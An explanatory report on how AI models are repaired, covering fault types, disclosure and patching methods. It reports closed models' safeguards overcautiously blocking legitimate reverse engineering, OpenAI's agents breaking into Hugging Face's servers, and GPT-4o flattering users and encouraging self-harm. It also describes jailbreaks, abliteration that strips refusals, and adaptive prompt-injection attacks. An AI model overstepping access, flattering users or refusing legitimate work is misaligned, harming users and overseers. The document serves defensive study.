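# Maintaining, patching and updating open-weight and closed AI models

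## What there is to maintain in an AI model, and who can change it

Maintaining an AI model means correcting, updating and eventually retiring it after its developer has released it. Much of this work resembles the upkeep of any software. Someone reports a fault, someone writes a fix, and the fix has to reach users. But most of what a model does comes from numbers that were set by training, and programmers neither wrote them nor can read off what each one is for. Who can repair a model, and how thoroughly, depends largely on who holds those numbers.

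The numbers are the model's weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as parameters that determine what output a model gives for an input, with values set during training on many examples. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with its developer and its chosen cloud partners. Everyone else uses the model over a network, through a chat page or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests).

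A model can have open weights without being open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. To repair such a model, outsiders can adjust its weights, but they cannot remove the offending examples from the original data and run the training again.

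### The layers of a deployed system

Someone who types a question into a chatbot uses more than a set of weights. On many services, the question first goes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The service puts a system prompt before the question, giving the model standing instructions about its role, tone and limits. Formatting code then turns the instructions and the conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The serving software, which loads the model's files and answers requests with them, uses the weights to compute the answer one token at a time. A second classifier may check the answer before the user sees it.

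The formatting step is easy to overlook. *Chat templates*, by Hugging Face (the company behind the main public site for sharing models), explains that a language model only continues a sequence of tokens. It therefore needs special markers to show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Developers ship a chat template with each model to supply those markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A companion Hugging Face piece, *Chat Templates*, adds that this usually happens without an error message.

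Serving software is a separate layer because a model's developer often does not write it. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, recommends three programs for running the model (vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers) and specifies which versions of a supporting library can be used.

With this many layers, a bad answer does not show which one is at fault. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a significant portion of the discrepancies in Kimi's performance came from misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The weights were presumably not at fault in those cases.

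### Three kinds of fault

Some faults are security holes in code. vLLM has a setting that lets a user forbid it to run any program code that comes packaged with a model. In March 2026 an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), disclosed that two of vLLM's files ignored the setting. Each had the value "true" written into it, at line 430 of one file and line 177 of the other, so that an attacker could publish a booby-trapped model and have its code run on the machine of a user who had expressly refused. The remedy in the entry is to replace the fixed value with the user's own choice, and to show an error if the model cannot run without the extra code. According to the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, the hole was present from version 0.10.1 and version 0.18.0 closed it. (Downloaded models can themselves be the hazard: *Vulnerable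 Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed the use of 16,977 vulnerable ones.)

Other faults are unwanted behaviour that a model picked up in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". During training, a reward signal meant to encourage that personality had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced it.

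OpenAI made the repair in several layers at different times. It retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and turned out to have the same habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

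The remaining kind of fault is a safeguard that people can get round. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6 in 2026 by interfering with its system instructions, and that the model then produced dangerous material about weapons and terrorism. The details come from Mindgard, which sells protection against such attacks, but jailbreaks are common enough that the claim is not surprising.

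Of these three examples, only the hole in vLLM resembles an ordinary software bug, because it is in two specific lines of code. A programmer can change those lines and check that the setting now holds for those two files whatever model the user loads. Such fixes can still be incomplete, since developers had already patched two related holes in vLLM and missed these lines both times. OpenAI traced the goblin habit to the training process, not to a place in the weights that someone could edit. Its remedy was to train differently next time and suppress the habit in the meantime.

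Safeguards have a more basic problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name on a web page, and the database carries it out. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. A language model cannot have such a guarantee, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and only predicts the next token. Blocking known bad phrases does not help much, since an attacker can always rephrase.

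David C is writing about prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is hidden in a document that the model processes, such as a job applicant's CV. A jailbreak comes directly from the user. The point about rephrasing seems to apply to jailbreaks too, because a developer can block the wording that Mindgard used without knowing how many other wordings would work. Developers can still make attacks rarer and less harmful. David C mainly emphasizes conventional limits outside the model, such as denying privileged tools to a model that reads emails from strangers. Those limits are ordinary code, so programmers can fix them line by line.

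### Who can do the repair

Four parties may be able to do any of this. The developer trained the model. A host runs a model, its own or someone else's, and sells access to it. A self-hoster is a person or organisation that runs downloaded weights on machines it controls. A maker of derivatives produces new models from an existing one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), merging it with other models, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

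One company can be more than one of these. Moonshot develops Kimi and also hosts it, competing with other hosts of the same weights. The developer of a closed model normally hosts it too, perhaps alongside a cloud partner, and there are no self-hosters. Derivatives of closed models exist only on the developer's terms. Some developers let customers fine-tune through an API, as NTIA notes, but the customer never holds the resulting model.

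The table shows who can change each layer once a system is in use. A checkpoint is a saved, complete set of a model's weights.

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a host | Open-weight model run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, where there is one | Host, which chooses the checkpoint or derivative it runs | User |
| System prompt | Developer in its own products; customers in what they build on the API | Host in its own products; customers in what they build on the API | User |
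| Prompt format | Developer | Host; with some hosts, the customer too | User, starting from the developer's template |
| Safeguard classifiers | Developer or cloud partner | Host, if it runs any | User, who may run none |
| Serving software | Developer or cloud partner | Host | User |

The last two columns show that the developer of an open-weight model can change only the template that comes with the weights. The developer or a maker of derivatives can publish a new checkpoint, but the host or the user decides whether to run it. Similarly, vLLM's programmers wrote the fix in version 0.18.0, but it protects only the machines where someone installs it.

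A few cells are less clear-cut in practice. For example, AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* explains how Amazon Bedrock customers can supply their own prompt format, so the customer may have caused a formatting fault on a hosted model.

### What a developer can take back

The basic difference between closed and open-weight models follows from the row for weights. A closed model's developer can update, restrict or withdraw it (Combating Terrorism Center, *Guardrails Under Test*), but nobody can recall an open-weight file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had been found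 in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, OpenAI could not have taken an equivalent step.

It could have removed the file from Hugging Face, but people who already have a copy can keep using it and share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which a file can be removed. Halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model, and a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's research body on AI risk.

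Users of released weights can also remove the safeguards. Classifiers released alongside the weights are separate programs that a self-hoster can choose not to run. The tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo current methods for making models resist such fine-tuning. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could tamper with every model they tested. When CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for models altered to stop refusing requests, it found more than 8,000 models. Özcan and colleagues note that users may also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data.

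Filtering harmful material out of the training data is a partial exception, because it is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to switch off its refusals. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the Institute found that filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues point to less favourable results, including one in which filtering did little for gpt-oss. Either way, developers do this filtering before they release a model.

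People jailbreak and misuse closed models too, but the developer can do more in response. When Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

When an open-weight model runs on a host's machines, the host can add a classifier, replace the weights or switch the model off, and all its customers get the change at once, much as with a closed model. But the change reaches only that host's customers. Moonshot could enforce the correct decoding settings only on its own API, and when it tested other companies' services, it found widespread differences from its own. Whether a host has reason to make such changes depends partly on cost.

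This middle case probably covers much of the use of the largest open models because of their size. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, come to about 1.56 terabytes according to the trade outlet Forkast, and few individuals own hardware that could run them. NTIA observed more generally that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are easier to apply. So even though nobody can recall the weights of a very large open model, most people may still use it through a modest number of companies.

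The lack of central control also protects the user. Downloaded models run on the user's own machine and do not need the internet (WYSU, 2026), so no developer can alter them against the user's will, whether to repair a fault, add a restriction or make one of the unannounced changes that users of hosted models sometimes suspect. Hugging Face had reason to value this independence in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

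## Finding a fault and reporting it to someone who can fix it

The developer of a closed model can notice faults more easily, because every request passes through machines that it or a cloud partner runs. OpenAI could measure the goblin habit only because it had ChatGPT's answers to count. Developers also search their records for misuse afterwards. Anthropic lists this kind of offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with unusually strict limits on help with hacking.

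The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for downloaded copies. Self-hosters' prompts and answers stay on their own machines, so the developer hears of a fault only if somebody mentions it, perhaps on the model's public Hugging Face discussion page, in a research paper or in a complaint from a host. Moonshot can monitor traffic on its own API for Kimi, but people who run the model themselves may well use it differently.

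Records of use help less with faults that nobody has triggered yet, so developers of both open-weight and closed models depend on testers to find them. Outsiders can test closed models too. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit, built 1,500 attacks from publicly documented techniques and ran them against each of four closed models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 of these for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The zeros apply only to that set of attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

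Outsiders can do more with open weights than with closed models. They can compare two checkpoints weight by weight, alter one and see what changes, and run as many tests as their hardware allows without a provider closing their account. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation makes the usual argument that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, so people can fix them. "See" is a little strong, since nobody can read a fault directly from the weights, but outsiders are free to test for faults.

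Attackers can also study open weights. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), closed models used to be harder to jailbreak because attackers could not use the model's internal parameters to design their attacks. That protection weakened in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute showed that a strong attack can rely on a model's responses alone. Overall, developers of closed models are probably better at noticing faults that appear in ordinary use, while open weights are better for finding faults that take a deliberate search.

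### Getting a report to the developer

Software security has an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and holds off publishing for a limited time, usually a few months, while the vendor prepares a fix. The time limit stops the vendor from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. If several vendors' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can tell them all. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.

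AI companies have adopted vulnerability disclosure policies unevenly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) looked at 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies, and vendors seldom accepted reports of certain problems, including jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which give users no place to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

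OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it. But someone who has signed may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

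Barton-Cooper and Gleave write as people who submit jailbreaks, and a developer might give more weight to the work of sorting through bad reports. Still, the terms they quote are the companies' own. The lack of a reporting channel is presumably worse for the developer of an open-weight model, who has no records of downloaded copies to consult instead.

### Reproducing the fault

The recipient then has to reproduce the fault, and the model's name is rarely enough to do that. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the main developers. The developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to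 a free-text box.

A report on an open-weight model also needs to give the exact checkpoint, any compression, the chat template, the decoding settings and the serving software. Moonshot traced many of Kimi's apparent failings to misused decoding settings, so a report that omits them could send its engineers looking for a fault in the model when the fault is in a host's configuration. The name of the problem can also mislead. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that "poisoning" can refer to training data, a document the model looks up or the description of a tool. Often a different party would have to clean up each one.

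Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a prompt that triggered a fault for the finder may not trigger it for the recipient. A useful report therefore states how often the prompt triggered the fault over many attempts, rather than giving a single screenshot.

Once the details of a fault are known, it is easier to confirm in an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can load the same file, even years later, and test for it. With a closed model, the developer may be the only one who can recreate the original conditions, and it can change the model or a classifier before anyone else has checked.

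All this takes skilled people's time, which is getting scarcer. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, said that the growing number of bugs found with AI was adding to the work of sorting and validating reports. Most of these bugs are in ordinary software, but some of the same coordinators would handle reports about AI models.

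### Rating a jailbreak's severity

In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow, while US officials stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. The dispute ended in export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the industry had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, and announces a draft scale that the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the draft as modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities.

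The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each step several times more serious than the last. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
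- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example when no fix is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that December would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability, even though the model's behaviour would be identical.

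This seems right as a measure of added danger. But it means that a capable open-weight release can lower the rating of a jailbreak in another developer's closed model, so a low rating does not show that the safeguard worked. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from Mozilla's bounty programme, counts the models and vendors a technique affects and gives a higher score when there are more. This count indicates how many developers have something to fix, whereas Anthropic's approach mainly concerns what an attacker gains.

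The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses four very similar criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then. Under the framework, developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through ordinary policies and security ratings.

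Critics mostly object to who does the rating. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the Amazon finding was minor, but presents the company as trying to write the rules for its whole industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome a shared scale and want it extended beyond cyberattacks. They worry that developers grade reports about their own models and look better when the grades are low, so they propose appeals to an independent expert. CNAS proposes that US government bodies reproduce and rate serious jailbreaks. The case for an outside judge looks stronger the more a rating determines how quickly a company must act. None of these scales would help much with a fault like excessive flattery, which is of no use to an attacker.

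### Telling everyone who has to act

Many people may run a faulty version of ordinary software, and the CVE list exists partly to inform them. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations give each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. From the record for the vLLM vulnerability, for instance, an administrator can learn which versions are affected and which version fixes it.

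This system is poorly suited to faults in a model's behaviour. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that many reports of biased models fall outside that definition, and proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design.

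NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the definition should stay as it is. Its test is whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in one particular model, or would merely restate that all models are open to a type of attack. NVIDIA thinks identifiers for jailbreaks would nearly always do the latter. It allows a possible exception for weights deliberately poisoned during training, because those are a specific file that people can track. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in keeping them off the list, but the argument is persuasive for most jailbreaks, where there is no fixed version to point to.

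This argument is less persuasive for a fault confined to one open-weight checkpoint and absent from the next. People who host that checkpoint themselves would want exactly what a CVE record offers. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act on, and generally not to problems on its own servers. By that logic, gpt-oss-120b is more like distributed software than like ChatGPT. But OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and directs reports of them to separate channels.

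Several researchers have tried to build a reporting system better suited to flaws in a model's behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the effort to a 2024 workshop, which called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. Longpre and others set out the case in a 2025 paper, and the effort produced a tool called FLARE-AI. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and directs reporters to the relevant authorities instead. Once reporters have filled in the form, which has only six compulsory fields, the tool produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, coordinators and databases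 to send it to.

One of those destinations is CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report, contact the affected vendors and issue a CVE identifier or a public note where appropriate. This could spare a finder from filling in a dozen forms. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July release as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

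### One fault in three models

Amazon found that Fable 5, when prompted in a certain way, identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says that Amazon told the US Commerce Department before it told Anthropic. Anthropic says only that the government became aware of a report. In either case, the report soon reached Anthropic, the only company able to change the model for everybody. Anthropic tested the technique and trained a new classifier against it, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Ordinary outsiders can no longer check how the old safeguards behaved.

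Anthropic also found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. It published this as evidence that the bypass was minor, and its account mentions no report to Moonshot. Moonshot may not consider the behaviour a fault if it never intended Kimi to refuse such requests. If it does, it can reproduce the behaviour, as can any host or well-equipped outsider, and then alter its own API and publish a new checkpoint. Moonshot can write to other hosts, but it has no list of self-hosters and can reach them only by a public announcement, which attackers can also read while old copies are still running.

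Suppose a small company has fine-tuned Kimi K2.7 on its own records, and a tester finds the same behaviour in the result. The tester tells the company, but neither knows yet whether the fault came from Kimi or the fine-tuning. To find out, someone has to run the original model with the same prompts and settings. If the original also fails, Moonshot needs to know, and so do the makers of other derivatives, whom Moonshot may not be able to identify. If the original refuses, the fine-tuning probably weakened the safeguard, and the repair is up to the company.

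Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so FLARE-AI does not yet trace a model's ancestry for the tester. If the company sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, the tester may not know that the model is built on Kimi. The report then reaches Kimi's developer only if the company passes it on.

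## Making the fix: filters, small add-on patches and retraining

After reproducing a fault, a developer has to decide how deep the repair should go. Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes minutes, while changing how the next model is trained can take months. Developers often make a shallow repair first to suppress the fault and a deeper one later to remove its cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

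### Changing the system prompt

The quickest repair is to edit the system prompt, which requires no training data or access to the weights. The change is usually a few hundred bytes of text and applies from the next request. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* describes an instruction in OpenAI's Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but a list like that covers only the creatures it names.

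In July 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) used the same method on Grok 4, which had been looking up Elon Musk's public statements before answering contested questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI added an instruction against this to the system prompt, with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

Prompt changes can have broad but uneven effects. In the same month, xAI instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and the New York Times tested how its answers changed. xAI's updates moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

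A faulty update takes effect as quickly as a fix. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes an update that accidentally restored discarded instructions for Grok's account on X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

Determined attackers are a bigger problem for prompt repairs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two ways of arranging prompts to resist prompt injection. Attacks from a fixed test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Prompt repairs are therefore best suited to faults that attackers have no reason to bring back, such as the goblins.

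### Retraining a safeguard classifier

A developer can also leave the model alone and improve the classifier that screens its traffic. For this it needs examples of what to block and what to let through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic generates them from a written list of harmful and permitted content, its "constitution". To respond to a new threat, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and train the classifier again. (Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 belongs to this family of repairs.)

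Changing a classifier's input can sometimes fix it without retraining. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for questions and another for answers. Attackers got around this system by having the model disguise its answers, which then looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They found that the existing question classifier could do this without special training.

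They then paid people to attack both systems, and counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The attackers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. But screening took about 50% more computing power.

Most of their later work went into reducing the computation this takes. The final version first uses a linear probe, which takes numbers that the model already computes while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Only suspicious exchanges get a second check, which uses more computation. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first classifiers, and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. A probe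 requires access to the model's internal numbers and, unlike a classifier that reads only text, would presumably need retraining whenever the model's weights change.

In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak that got all eight answers in the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence, though Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

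Developers of open-weight models can publish classifiers too. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at 16 bits each, so someone self-hosting a small model may need twice the hardware to run both. Classifiers also make mistakes. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama Guard's labels with those of five human raters and found 78% agreement, excluding cases the raters found unclear. The raters agreed with each other only 75% of the time, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

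### A learned prefix

The next method resembles a system prompt but consists of numbers instead of text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A system prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens, but the patch in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) is a sequence of 50 embeddings whose values come from training and need not correspond to any words.

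In one paper's scenario, a vendor's customers are running a released model, *M*, that turns out to have a safety fault. The vendor uses a safer model, *M′*, as a teacher to train a prefix *P*, a table with 50 rows and 4,096 columns. It sends the prefix to the customers, who place it in front of every prompt *x* to form the combined input [*P*; *x*]. *M*'s weights don't change, and a customer can undo the repair by leaving out the prefix.

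Training has two stages. In the first, the teacher answers a set of prompts, and the vendor adjusts *P* until *M* tends to produce the same answers. The quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(P) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_M\big(y^*_t \mid [P;x],\,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

Here *y\** is the teacher's answer to *x*, *y\*ₜ* is its token at position *t*, and *y\*₍<ₜ₎* is everything before that position. The term π_M(…) is the probability that *M*, with the prefix in front, gives to the teacher's next token. The logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. The minus sign therefore makes the sum a penalty that grows as *M* gives the teacher's tokens lower probabilities. At each step, the training program calculates how the penalty would change with each number in *P* and shifts the numbers slightly to lower it.

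The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer, *y_w*, comes from the teacher, and the rejected one, *y_l*, comes from the original model. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and it minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_{M^+}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_M(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{M^+}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

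where *M⁺* is the original model with the prefix in front. From the inside out:

- The first fraction compares how likely the safer answer is with the prefix and without it. Its logarithm is positive if the prefix has made that answer more likely.
- The second fraction does the same for the original, less safe answer. Subtracting its logarithm means that *P* also gets credit for making this answer less likely.
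- β scales the difference. Arif and colleagues mostly set it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A difference of zero becomes 0.5, and a large positive difference approaches 1.
- The logarithm and the minus sign turn this into a penalty, and 𝔼 stands for the average over all pairs.

Suppose the prefix doubles the probability of the safer answer and halves the probability of the original. The difference is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.139, applying σ gives 0.535, and the penalty is 0.626. If the prefix changed nothing, the penalty would be 0.693. Because both fractions compare *M⁺* with *M*, a safe answer that was already likely does not by itself lower the penalty.

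Arif and colleagues needed both stages. The first stage alone produced fluent text but left toxicity close to its original level, and the model ranked the safer answer above the other only about half the time, no better than chance. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but made the text worse.

They also discarded weak pairs. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if the two answers differed by more than 0.3 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1 and the preferred answer scored no more than 0.5. Otherwise the prefix might have learned to favour a bad answer over a slightly worse one. When they initialised *P* with the embeddings of a short instruction to answer safely, 82% of test prompts produced no toxic answer, compared with 34% when they initialised it randomly.

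Training the prefix requires access to the weights of the model being repaired, because the calculation uses them. It requires only text from the teacher, so the teacher can belong to another model family. When Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2 with answers from Aya-23, a multilingual model, 8% of prompts still led to a toxic answer, compared with 18% when the teacher was a detoxified Llama-2.

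### The size of the patch

A prefix of 50 embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers, has 204,800 parameters. Llama-2-7B has roughly 6.7 billion, so the prefix adds about 0.003%. At 16 bits per parameter, the prefix takes up 0.4 MB and the model about 13 GB.

Arif and colleagues also report that their prefix has 0.2 million parameters, but the saved file is 4.71 MB. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the prefix would take only 0.8 MB, so most of the file is presumably something else. This makes little practical difference, since the file is still about 2,800 times smaller than the model.

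Arif and colleagues use the same patch size, 4.71 MB, when they extend the comparison to a 70-billion-parameter model. But each Llama-2-70B embedding has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 7B model, so its prefix would be twice as large and one trained for the 7B model would not fit. Llama-3-8B embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the same as the 7B model's, but the two models encode tokens differently, so there is no reason to expect a Llama-2 prefix to work on Llama-3. A vendor therefore has to train a separate patch for each model. Training one took Arif and colleagues 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with 24,576 pairs and about 96 hours for the detoxified Llama-2 teacher. The patch saves data and time only if a safe teacher already exists, because otherwise somebody has to make one first.

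### How well the prefix worked

Arif and colleagues tested for three risks. For toxicity, they used prompts known to provoke offensive text, with 25 attempts at each. For gender bias, they used prompts about people in professional settings and counted sentences with gendered words. For harmfulness, they used 320 dangerous requests. They compared the patched model with the original, the teacher, and the original with an added written instruction such as "Generate safe responses."

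| Test | Model | Original | Written instruction | Prefix patch | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic answer | Llama-2-7B | 99% | 83% | 13% | 47% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98% | 89% | 46% | 36% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 97% | 90% | 13% | 17% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
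| Dangerous requests answered | Gemma2-9B | 68% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 70% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

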